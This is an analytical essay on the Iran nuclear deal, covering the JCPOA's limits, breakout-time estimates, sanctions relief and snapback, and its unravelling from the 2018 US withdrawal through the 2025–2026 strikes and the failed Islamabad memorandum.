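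Pauly also points to Israel, which came close to bombing Iran's nuclear sites between 2010 and early 2012. The Obama administration refused to give Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed, and for a while sent senior officials there so often that an attack would have been embarrassing. Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli strike had faded. Pauly argues that Iran's need to know that Washington controlled the use of force explains this timing much better than threats do.

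There are two problems with this. First, Mousavian said in June 2012 that most people in Iran did not think Israel could attack alone and worried about the United States instead. Second, the American threat was growing as the Israeli one faded. The Pentagon moved aircraft to the Gulf where Iran could see them, and let it be known that it had a bomb that could threaten Fordow. According to the Washington Institute, Abbas Araghchi, one of Rouhani's negotiators, reportedly said that Iranian commanders had worried every night about an American attack the next morning. Iran may have felt less threatened by Israel, but it still seems to have feared an attack by the United States.

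Khamenei did not come to trust the United States either. Salehi had persuaded him to allow the talks by arguing that Iran had nothing to lose by testing the Americans. The interim agreement continued that test at low risk, because Iran could restore most of what it gave up within months.

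## What Iran and the six powers exchanged in 2015

The two sides took almost twenty months to settle the final terms, renewing the interim agreement of November 2013 while they negotiated. They announced the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Six days later, the UN Security Council annexed it to the 104-page *Resolution 2231*.

According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If Iran accepted limits that achieved this, the six powers and the European Union would lift their sanctions over its nuclear programme.

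### What Iran gave up and what it kept

The deal set three main limits on Iran's enrichment program. Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, in 5,060 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. It could not enrich above 3.67 percent, a level that suits power reactors. And it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. In *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide whose contributors included both supporters and opponents of the agreement, Samore (2015) calculated that Iran would have to take two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and get rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium.

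| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Research with uranium on only four advanced models, without collecting the product | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched hexafluoride | 15 years |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |
| No new heavy-water reactors and no plutonium separation | 15 years |
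| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Export of all spent fuel from Arak | Life of the reactor |
| No work on listed components of a nuclear explosive | No end date |

Iran could keep Fordow, the plant inside a mountain, but had to turn it into a research centre. It kept 1,044 centrifuges there in six cascades. Two of the cascades would make stable isotopes in partnership with Russia, and the other four would stand idle.

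At Arak, the concern was plutonium, the other bomb material, which forms in reactor fuel. Iran agreed to remove the unfinished reactor's core vessel and fill the vessel with concrete. It would then rebuild the reactor with foreign help, using a design that would not produce weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. Samore's team thought this closed the plutonium route for the foreseeable future, because reversing the changes would take years and inspectors would easily notice.

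Inspectors could visit Natanz daily. Iran also agreed to follow the Additional Protocol again and to seek its ratification after eight years. The longest monitoring commitments, on uranium ore and centrifuge rotors, were aimed at secret enrichment plants. Such a plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so if inspectors could account for all the ore and every rotor, Iran would need a second, secret supply of both.

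The deal also set a timetable for disputes over sites Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and it and Iran then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, the dispute went to the Joint Commission, on which Iran, the six powers and the EU had one vote each. The commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. A decision needed only five of the eight votes, so the United States, the EU and the three European governments could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

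That makes 24 days, which critics considered long enough to clean up a small laboratory. The delay could be longer, because the count began only with the formal request for access, and the agreement set no deadline for the exchange of questions that came first. But inspectors also had their ordinary rights of access under the Additional Protocol, and Iran had never before accepted a procedure in which other governments could outvote it.

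The agreement required much less of Iran about its past. Iran promised to answer the IAEA's questions about earlier weapons research by 15 October 2015, and the agency was to give its final assessment by 15 December. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards, including computer modelling until 2009, which Iran continued to deny. Pauly calls the result "an agreed-upon fiction" and quotes Secretary of State John Kerry, who said a month before the deal that the United States had "absolute knowledge" of what Iran had done.

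The documents Israel stole in 2018 allow a partial check on Kerry's confidence. Pauly compares them with what the IAEA had published by 2011 and finds that they mostly add detail about activities the agency already knew of. But Iran had received more foreign bomb designs than outsiders realized, and Israeli officials say they had not previously connected a tunnel complex at the Parchin military site with the weapons programme. In Pauly's view, letting Iran avoid a confession removed one of the dangers of complying, because Iran would not reveal anything that could provoke new demands. But he has no record of American negotiators showing Iran what they knew, as Kappes had shown Libya.

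### How long a bomb's worth of uranium would take

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium processed with how far its enrichment rises. Turning natural uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. Breakout time in years is therefore roughly:

**5,000 ÷ (number of centrifuges × units each produces in a year)**

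If an IR-1 centrifuge produces 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them would take 1.1 years, or about 13 months, to produce 5,000 units. At the same rate, the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had before the deal would take 0.29 years, or three and a half months.

According to the Washington Institute, American officials assumed that an IR-1 centrifuge produced 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66.

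| Units per centrifuge per year | 5,060 centrifuges | 19,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 18 months | 5 months |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 3 months |

These figures assume that Iran starts from natural uranium. A stock of enriched uranium shortens the time because it is "stored enrichment work", as the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser put it, quoted in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen estimated that the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in early 2015 would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but three if they used the enriched stock. Using the stock and all 18,000 of its IR-1 centrifuges could have cut the time to four to six weeks.

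This is why the 300-kilogram limit mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. At 3.67 percent enrichment, 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contain only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 25. Producing that stockpile takes roughly 800 of the 5,000 units of work, so starting from it would cut the 13 months to about 11.

The estimate also depends on what Iran could do with the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it put into storage. The critic Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to suppose that a government racing for a bomb would leave them there. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but argues that installing, balancing and starting thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time. Iran also had to remove the pipework that had connected them. JINSA, a Washington group that favored tougher terms, wanted Iran to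 destroy the surplus equipment, which would certainly have been safer. Storage let Iran recover its programme if the other side broke the agreement, which was presumably one reason Iran insisted on keeping the machines.

A year's breakout time would not give other governments a full year to respond. Heinonen thought that if Iran broke the limits openly, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the breach, collecting and analysing samples could take three months or more. But after producing the uranium, Iran would still have to turn it into a working bomb. The breakout calculation covers only declared plants, not secret ones, and does not account for whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb.

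### Which sanctions ended

The six powers lifted sanctions in three different ways, and Iran's protection against their return depended on which one they used.

The Security Council ended its earlier resolutions on Iran but kept some restrictions. For five years, governments needed its approval to sell Iran major weapons. The same requirement lasted eight years for missile technology and ten for sensitive nuclear goods. These periods ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, when the agreement came into effect.

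The EU repealed its main economic sanctions, including those on oil, banking, shipping and insurance. It also removed most of the Iranian banks on its blacklist, which let them use the SWIFT payments network again. For up to eight years, it kept sanctions aimed directly at nuclear and missile work.

The United States eased its sanctions mostly through waivers. Congress had written the main oil and banking sanctions into law, so Obama could suspend but not repeal them. He also revoked several of his own executive orders and removed Iranian banks and companies from the American blacklist. The administration promised only to "seek" repeal of the laws, in October 2023 or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A future president could restore the waived sanctions by letting the waivers lapse.

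The American relief also covered only secondary sanctions, which threatened foreign companies. American companies still could not trade with Iran, apart from a few exceptions for civilian aircraft, carpets and food such as pistachios and caviar, and for foreign subsidiaries that obtained a licence. Payments passing through American banks remained illegal, and sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles stayed in place. A European bank could therefore lend to an Iranian company without being punished, as long as it avoided dollars and made sure nobody still on the blacklist was involved.

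Most of the frozen money Iran would recover was its own oil revenue, but estimates of the amount differed widely. Jacob Lew, the US treasury secretary, told Congress in July 2015 that Iran had more than $100 billion in restricted reserves abroad but could use only about half, because the rest was committed to projects with China or lent to Iranian borrowers who could not repay it. The governor of Iran's central bank put the usable amount at $29 billion. Donald Trump often spoke of $150 billion.

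Iran's largest benefit was the lifting of sanctions, which Pauly counts as coercive assurance, not as an inducement. He quotes the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who also thinks inducements played a smaller part unless the term includes sanctions relief. Iran also got some new benefits. The United States would license sales of airliners, and the other governments would help with the Arak reactor, nuclear medicine and fusion research. These look small beside the oil and banking relief, and the agreement attached no sum of money to them.

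### Who had to move first

Libya had made each of its large concessions before receiving the matching benefit. Iran got better protection than that.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | The negotiators finished the agreement |
| 20 July 2015 | The Security Council endorsed it |
| 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day: the EU and the United States prepared the legal orders lifting sanctions, and Iran began dismantling equipment |
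| 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day: the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished, and the sanctions relief took effect |
| October 2023 | Transition Day: the EU was to end more sanctions, the US administration to seek repeal of its laws and Iran to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol |
| October 2025 | Termination Day: the Security Council was to close the case |

Iran still had to act first, removing centrifuges and shipping out uranium while the main sanctions remained in force. But the other side had already issued the orders to lift them, which took effect as soon as the IAEA confirmed that the work was done. Iran therefore relied on the inspectors' verdict and had less need to trust that Washington would decide to reward it afterwards.

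### How snapback worked

Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the deal's snapback procedure, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

1. A participant that believed another was breaking the agreement took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle it.
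2. If that failed, the complaint could go to the foreign ministers, to a three-member advisory board, or to both at once, for another 15 days. The board's opinion was not binding.
3. The commission had five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining government still wasn't satisfied, and considered the breach "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council.
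5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
6. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight, Greenwich Mean Time, after the thirtieth day.

The process took about 65 days without extensions. Any participating state could start it, and the United States, Britain or France could then finish it alone by vetoing the resolution in step five. Russia and China had accepted a procedure that their own vetoes could not block. Iran could use the same complaints procedure, but the Council had no comparable penalty to impose if the United States broke the deal. Iran could only stop keeping its own commitments.

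Snapback made the threat against Iran more believable, but it also illustrates Pauly's assurance dilemma. One government could trigger it by believing, or just claiming, that Iran had cheated, without any finding by the Council, so compliance alone could not protect Iran. The procedure could only restore all the old resolutions at once, and Iran stated in advance that it would treat this as grounds to abandon its side of the deal. A government with a smaller complaint could instead withdraw part of its own relief, but Iran reserved the right to respond to that in the same way.

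The resolution gave foreign companies little protection if sanctions returned. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, provided the work was consistent with the old resolutions as well as the new one. A company planning a ten-year investment had to consider that its business could become illegal within about two months.

### What the agreement left out

The JCPOA was, in its own wording, a set of "voluntary measures" rather than a treaty. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, which Obama had no prospect of getting. Instead, a law of May 2015 gave Congress 60 days to review the agreement, as the Institute for Palestine Studies recounts. Opponents in the Senate lacked the votes to proceed with a resolution of disapproval, so the deal went ahead without congressional approval. The same law required the president to certify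 every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the relief still served American interests, which gave any later president a regular occasion to reconsider.

The text reflected this weakness. The EU promised without qualification to impose no new nuclear sanctions. The United States promised only that its administration would refrain from imposing them, consistent with the separate roles of the president and Congress. This promise did not bind Congress or the next administration. The United States later called the JCPOA a "non-binding political arrangement" in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020).

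A treaty would have been harder for the United States to leave, but it might not have kept the country in. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice. The bigger problem for Iran was that the United States would lose very little by leaving. The agreement did not entitle Iran to compensation, money or technology if the Americans reneged. In 2021, three years after the American withdrawal, Iran's supreme leader complained that the United States had left the deal "at no cost".

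Iran also received no real security assurance. The parties reaffirmed the principles of the UN Charter, which already bound them, but made no specific promise not to attack Iran or try to overthrow its government. Even Britain's 2006 letter to Libya had gone further. The agreement omitted such a promise because the parties had decided to discuss only the nuclear programme, and discussing Iran's security would have raised the question of how its missiles and allied militias affected its neighbours' security. Without that promise, Iran had little beyond its remaining nuclear capability to discourage an attack.

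### The critics' case and the replies

The most serious objection was that the limits expired. From the eleventh year Iran could begin replacing its old centrifuges with better ones, and after fifteen years it could enrich any amount of uranium to any level. Estimates in Samore's guide of breakout time by year 15 ranged from a few weeks to a few months. Iran's plan for the later years was confidential until the Associated Press reported its contents in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) then used them to estimate how quickly breakout time would shrink. Snapback would expire in October 2025, several years before the most important limits.

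Defenders replied that Iran would never be free to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still forbade it, the ban on weapons-related research had no end date, and some of the monitoring would last until 2041. The agreement also didn't restrict what other governments could do if Iran expanded its programme after 2030. Defenders also asked what the alternative was, since in 2015 Iran was already two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb. This is a good argument for signing the deal, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The agreement gained time, and whether that justified the concessions depended on how the governments used it. Iran probably wouldn't have accepted a permanent ban, given how quickly it had rejected the European proposal of 2005.

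Critics also complained that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, while giving it money it could spend on both. The Security Council "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, wording that the resolution uses for requests rather than binding orders. Defenders replied that the United States had kept its separate sanctions on missiles and terrorism, and that adding those demands would probably have prevented any agreement. A nuclear-armed Iran with the same missiles and allies would also have been more dangerous. But the critics were right that Iran could use nuclear sanctions relief to pay for the activities that the other sanctions were meant to stop.

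The third complaint was that the six powers had accepted enrichment after the Security Council had demanded for years that Iran suspend it. The complaint has some force. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that one year's fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 units of enrichment work. Iran's 5,060 centrifuges would have needed about 22 years to produce that much, and Russia supplied the fuel anyway. The programme was far too small to fuel a power station, but it could have made enough material for a bomb in about a year.

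Defenders could answer that this was why a cap was useful: as Burns argued, nobody could take away what Iran had learned. They could add that a small, closely watched programme was better than a large one under a ban Iran was ignoring. Resolution 2231 stated that the deal set no precedent for other countries, but other governments could still see that Iran had defied the Council for nine years and kept its centrifuges.

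## How the Iran bargain came apart, 2016 to December 2026

The 2015 agreement worked much as written for a little over two years. From January 2016 the IAEA reported every three months and each time found Iran within its limits on centrifuges, enrichment and enriched uranium. In the clearest lapse, Iran's stock of heavy water twice passed the agreed 130 tonnes, by less than a tonne each time, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad.

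### What Iran received while the deal lasted

Iran's oil exports had fallen to about 1.1 million barrels a day under the sanctions. They passed 2 million during 2016 and were close to their 2011 level by early 2018. The economy grew by more than 12 percent in the first year of sanctions relief, mostly because of oil.

The large European banks did not return to Iran. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and other banks remembered it. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was now safe. Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any. Levey, who had run the US Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran until 2011, pointed out that Washington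 was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do.

The governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, complained in April 2016 that his country had gained "almost nothing" from the deal. He understated the gains in oil, but his complaint described banking fairly well. Aircraft sales were slow too. Iran's national airline ordered 100 planes from Airbus and 80 from Boeing, but received only three, all from Airbus, before the sanctions returned. The largest Western energy investment came only in July 2017, when the French company Total signed a contract to develop part of the South Pars gas field alongside the Chinese state company CNPC.

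The United States lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift, but Iran gained less than it had expected. Part of the shortfall came from the American sanctions that remained, and the rest from doubt about the deal's future. Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal in 2016, so banks had to consider what he might do long before he acted.

### The American withdrawal

In October 2017 Trump refused to certify that the relief still served American interests. In January 2018 he renewed the waivers for what he said was the last time, and told the Europeans to fix the deal's flaws by May. British, French and German diplomats came close to agreeing with the State Department on missiles and inspections, but not on the expiry dates. On 30 April the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran. Trump announced the American withdrawal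 on 8 May.

He largely repeated the objections that critics had raised in 2015, above all that the deal's limits had expiry dates and that it did not cover Iran's missiles and armed allies. He also said the Israeli documents proved that Iran had lied about its past. He did not cite any finding by inspectors that Iran had breached the limits, and the head of the IAEA said the next day that Iran was carrying out its commitments.

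Trump also bypassed the snapback procedure, which would have required him to accuse Iran of serious non-performance. He ended the waivers, and American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment, an end to support for Iran's allies in Lebanon, Yemen and Gaza, and withdrawal from Syria. Iran had accepted the 2015 deal after the United States reduced its demands, and Washington was now asking for much more than it had before 2013.

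### How the sanctions reached European companies

Britain, France, Germany and the EU stayed in the deal and told their companies they could keep trading with Iran, but few large ones did. Eight days after Trump's announcement, Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and American investors held over 30 percent of its shares, so it could not risk losing access to the United States for one gas field. Total left Iran that August. CNPC took over its share of the project, then left in 2019.

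The EU tried to protect its companies with a blocking statute that forbade them to obey the restored American sanctions. But a company that wanted to leave Iran could say it was leaving for commercial reasons. Even the EU's lender, the European Investment Bank, would not finance projects in Iran, because it raised money on American markets. In November 2018 SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks again, though European law no longer required it to.

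In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to arrange trade with Iran without moving money across its border. A European firm buying Iranian goods would pay a European firm selling to Iran, and inside Iran the Iranian importer would pay the Iranian exporter. INSTEX handled only goods such as medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it three years later.

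The EU sincerely promised sanctions relief but couldn't deliver it, because relief depended on companies that risked losing more in the United States than they could gain in Iran. Washington at first let eight of Iran's oil customers, including China and India, keep buying limited amounts, but it ended those exemptions in May 2019. By that summer, most estimates of Iran's oil exports were below 500,000 barrels a day, less than half the lowest level before the 2015 deal.

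### Iran's return to enrichment

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the withdrawal, hoping that the Europeans would offset some of its losses. On 8 May 2019 Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would begin to exceed them, one step every sixty days, and would reverse each step if sanctions relief returned. In July Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit and began enriching to 4.5 percent. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges.

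Iran took the larger steps after attacks on its programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, which it began doing in January 2021, and to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which it did in February. In April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran began enriching to 60 percent, a level power reactors do not need.

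| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Breakout time, by American estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 3.67% | About 170 kg | About 12 months |
| Early 2021 | 20% | About 3,000 kg | 3 to 4 months |
| February 2023 | 60% | About 3,800 kg | About 12 days |
| June 2025 | 60% | About 9,900 kg | Probably under a week |

The weights are for the uranium alone. On that measure, the 2015 limit of 300 kilograms of hexafluoride comes to about 203 kilograms.

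Breakout time fell so far because enriching uranium to 60 percent takes more than 95 percent of the work of reaching weapon grade. By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level, 184.1 kilograms at up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kilograms at up to 5 percent, according to IAEA figures in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport 2026), an Arms Control Association analysis. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further.

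### The failed revival of 2021 and 2022

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 promising to return to the deal if Iran did. Talks began in Vienna that April. European diplomats carried messages between the two sides because Iran refused to meet the Americans directly. The talks paused after six rounds for Iran's presidential election. The winner, the hard-liner Ebrahim Raisi, did not resume them until late November.

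By March 2022 the two sides had agreed on most of a text. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, held it up by demanding that Western sanctions not affect its trade with Iran. Iran also wanted the United States to take the Revolutionary Guard off its list of terrorist organizations, and Biden refused. In August the EU circulated what it called a final text. Iran's reply asked for firmer guarantees and for the IAEA to end its investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The talks stopped in September, just as protests broke out across Iran over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody. Western governments also learned that Iran was supplying Russia with attack drones.

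The guarantee was the hardest of these problems to solve. Iran wanted assurance that the next president would not leave again, and Biden's negotiators truthfully said they could not give it. Iran had accepted that risk in 2015, but by 2022 it had seen the United States leave the deal and reimpose sanctions.

A smaller, informal exchange seems to have briefly slowed the programme. In 2023 the United States and Iran arranged to swap prisoners and to move $6 billion of Iran's frozen oil money from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. From June Iran cut its output of 60 percent uranium from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3. After Hamas attacked Israel in October, Washington and Qatar agreed to withhold the money, and by the end of November Iran's output had returned to about 9 kilograms a month. The timing suggests a link, but neither side published terms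 for the slowdown.

### War and snapback in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, restored his policy of "maximum pressure" and wrote to Ali Khamenei proposing talks. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, from April, with Oman mediating. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over the undeclared sites. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet again on 15 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June and dropped its heaviest bombs on Fordow. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June, after twelve days.

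Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors back into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr reactor, but not into the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to delay it for six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a procedure for inspecting the bombed sites, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old UN resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

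Russia and China could not block the procedure, as its designers had intended, but it did not change what Iran did. Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions, and American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, then formally ended it after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution on 20 November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport 2025). The penalty the Europeans had threatened mattered far less to Iran than relief from American sanctions, which the Europeans could no longer offer.

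### Pressure without believable relief

The years after 2018 come close to a test of heavy sanctions without a credible way for Iran to get them lifted. Iran lost more of its oil exports in 2019 than at any time before the 2015 agreement, yet it agreed to no new limits. By contrast, Iran stopped 20 percent enrichment and then gave up most of its stock of enriched uranium between 2013 and 2015, when the two sides exchanged small steps and each could see the other keep its word.

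The comparison is imperfect because relief was not the only thing that changed. The demands of 2018 went far beyond those of 2015, and Iran might have refused them even from a government it trusted. Pressure also weakened after 2020, when small Chinese refineries began buying large amounts of Iranian oil at a discount. Supporters of maximum pressure say it needed more time and stricter enforcement. Nobody can rule that out, although Iran's nuclear programme kept growing in the meantime.

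The 2022 talks are better evidence. The United States offered roughly the same sanctions relief as in 2015 in return for roughly the same nuclear limits, but this time Iran did not accept. In the simple model, the American withdrawal had raised q_c, the chance of punishment after complying. But Iran also had a different president, more oil income from China and a much stronger nuclear programme to give up, so the loss of trust was probably only one of its reasons for refusing.

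### The talks of February 2026

Witkoff and Araghchi resumed talks in February 2026, after Iran's security forces had violently put down nationwide protests and while the United States was building up its forces in the region. They held a third round in Geneva on 26 February. According to the officials Davenport relies on, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel research reactors. It would enrich to no more than 20 percent, in up to 30 cascades of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges, under broad IAEA oversight and without stockpiling enriched gas. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium.

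The United States wanted Iran to end all enrichment, dismantle its facilities and have its enriched uranium removed. Witkoff offered free reactor fuel for life in exchange. Iran called this an assault on its dignity, as it had called the 2005 European package an insult.

The Iranian proposal would have left a large programme once the pause ended. Iran's IR-6 cascades have held up to 174 machines, and outside estimates of each machine's output start at about five separative work units a year. At that rate, thirty such cascades could do about 26,000 units of work a year, enough to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in roughly ten weeks, compared with about a year under the 2015 limits. Davenport agrees that the offer was too loose, but calls it an opening bid and argues that Witkoff misunderstood it. Witkoff believed, for instance, that Iran was secretly hoarding fuel at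 the Tehran Research Reactor, although the IAEA had published the amount.

Oman's foreign minister reported substantial progress, and the two sides scheduled technical talks for 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the first strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Trump said a few days later that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress on 18 March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous June.

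This was the second time in nine months that Iran was attacked while more talks were scheduled. Iran's leaders now had strong reason to expect punishment whether or not they complied, and no American statement was likely to change their minds.

### The June memorandum

Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in early April. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports, so by the spring each side was blocking trade that the other needed.

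On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) gives its fourteen paragraphs, which divide as follows.

| | From signing | Under a final deal, due in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Waive sanctions on oil sales and the related banking, insurance and shipping; lift the blockade within 30 days; impose no new sanctions; start releasing frozen funds | End all American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule; withdraw forces from near Iran; agree with regional partners on a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion |
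| Iran | Use its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days; leave its nuclear programme as it was | Dilute its enriched uranium, at a minimum, under IAEA supervision; settle the future of enrichment |
| Both | End the war; neither attack nor threaten each other | Obtain a binding Security Council resolution |

In the bargains of 2003 and 2015 the state giving up its programme had to act first, but in 2026 the benefits came first. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the two sides would not begin negotiating the final deal until the oil waivers, the release of funds and the lifting of the blockade had started. Iran could legally sell oil for dollars for the first time since 2018. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, a critical brief for the Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch, point out that even the interim agreement of 2013 made Iran dilute half its uranium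 enriched to 20 percent at once, whereas the memorandum would have left the stock untouched if talks failed.

Iran got these terms because it could now offer to reopen the strait. Washington agreed to them mainly for that reason, so the memorandum is weak evidence of what nuclear concessions sanctions relief can secure.

Unlike the earlier bargains, it also contained a specific, written American promise not to attack and the $300 billion, which was an inducement in Pauly's strict sense and far larger than anything offered to Libya or Iran before. But nobody had agreed to pay the money. The White House denied having promised it and said that allies in the region might provide it, according to the Washington Examiner's *READ IN FULL* (2026).

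The two governments were closer on enrichment than they had been in February. Trump spoke in May of a 20-year suspension and suggested in June that 15 years would be enough. Iran would accept a suspension but wanted a shorter one, and it insisted on keeping the uranium. Iranian sources in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour 2026) attribute that demand to the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who reportedly feared that sending the uranium abroad would leave Iran more exposed to attack.

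### How the memorandum failed

The US Treasury issued the oil licence on 22 June, and it was to run until 21 August. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), it covered shipping, insurance and payments in dollars. Negotiators met in Switzerland and set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes.

Fighting resumed over the strait before the United States and Iran had settled anything. The memorandum left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman, and Iran meant to control the traffic and eventually charge ships for passage. In late June, drones hit ships using a route along Oman's coast to avoid Iranian waters. The United States blamed Iran and bombed it, but talks still continued in Doha (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). On 7 July, after attacks on three more tankers, the United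 States revoked the oil licence, which had lasted fifteen days (*U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*, CBS News 2026). American forces struck Iran again the same day, and the ceasefire collapsed.

Iran's foreign ministry called the decision a gross breach of the memorandum's tenth paragraph, according to Kolinichenko (2026) of the Russian state news site Vesti. Iran has a case, since that paragraph promised waivers "until the termination of sanctions" and attached no other condition. But Iran had promised its best efforts to protect shipping, and attacking tankers plainly broke that promise. A senior American official had earlier described the relief as "a dial" that Washington would turn up when Iran behaved well, according to KQ2's *US releases official agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran had not agreed in writing that Washington could also reduce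 the relief.

The memorandum made commitments on behalf of both countries' allies, but Netanyahu said that it did not bind Israel, and he kept Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. Trump threatened to resume the attacks if no final deal followed, although the memorandum's first paragraph ruled out threats, and the promise not to attack lasted less than two weeks.

### The position in early December 2026

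In late August the Trump administration announced "Operation Economic Outcast", a campaign to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners, and American strikes resumed around the same time. By early September the campaign's sanctions had reached one branch of an Egyptian bank, according to *Trump turns to a dual economic and military approach* (ABC News 2026). To hurt Iran much more, sanctions would have had to reach China, whose president Trump was preparing to host.

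Later that month, negotiators in New York discussed a staged exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait, the United States would lift the blockade and Iran might recover some frozen money. Diplomats and officials said in MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Under the 2015 deal, sanctions relief began once the IAEA verified that Iran had met its commitments, but inspectors no longer had the access they needed to do that.

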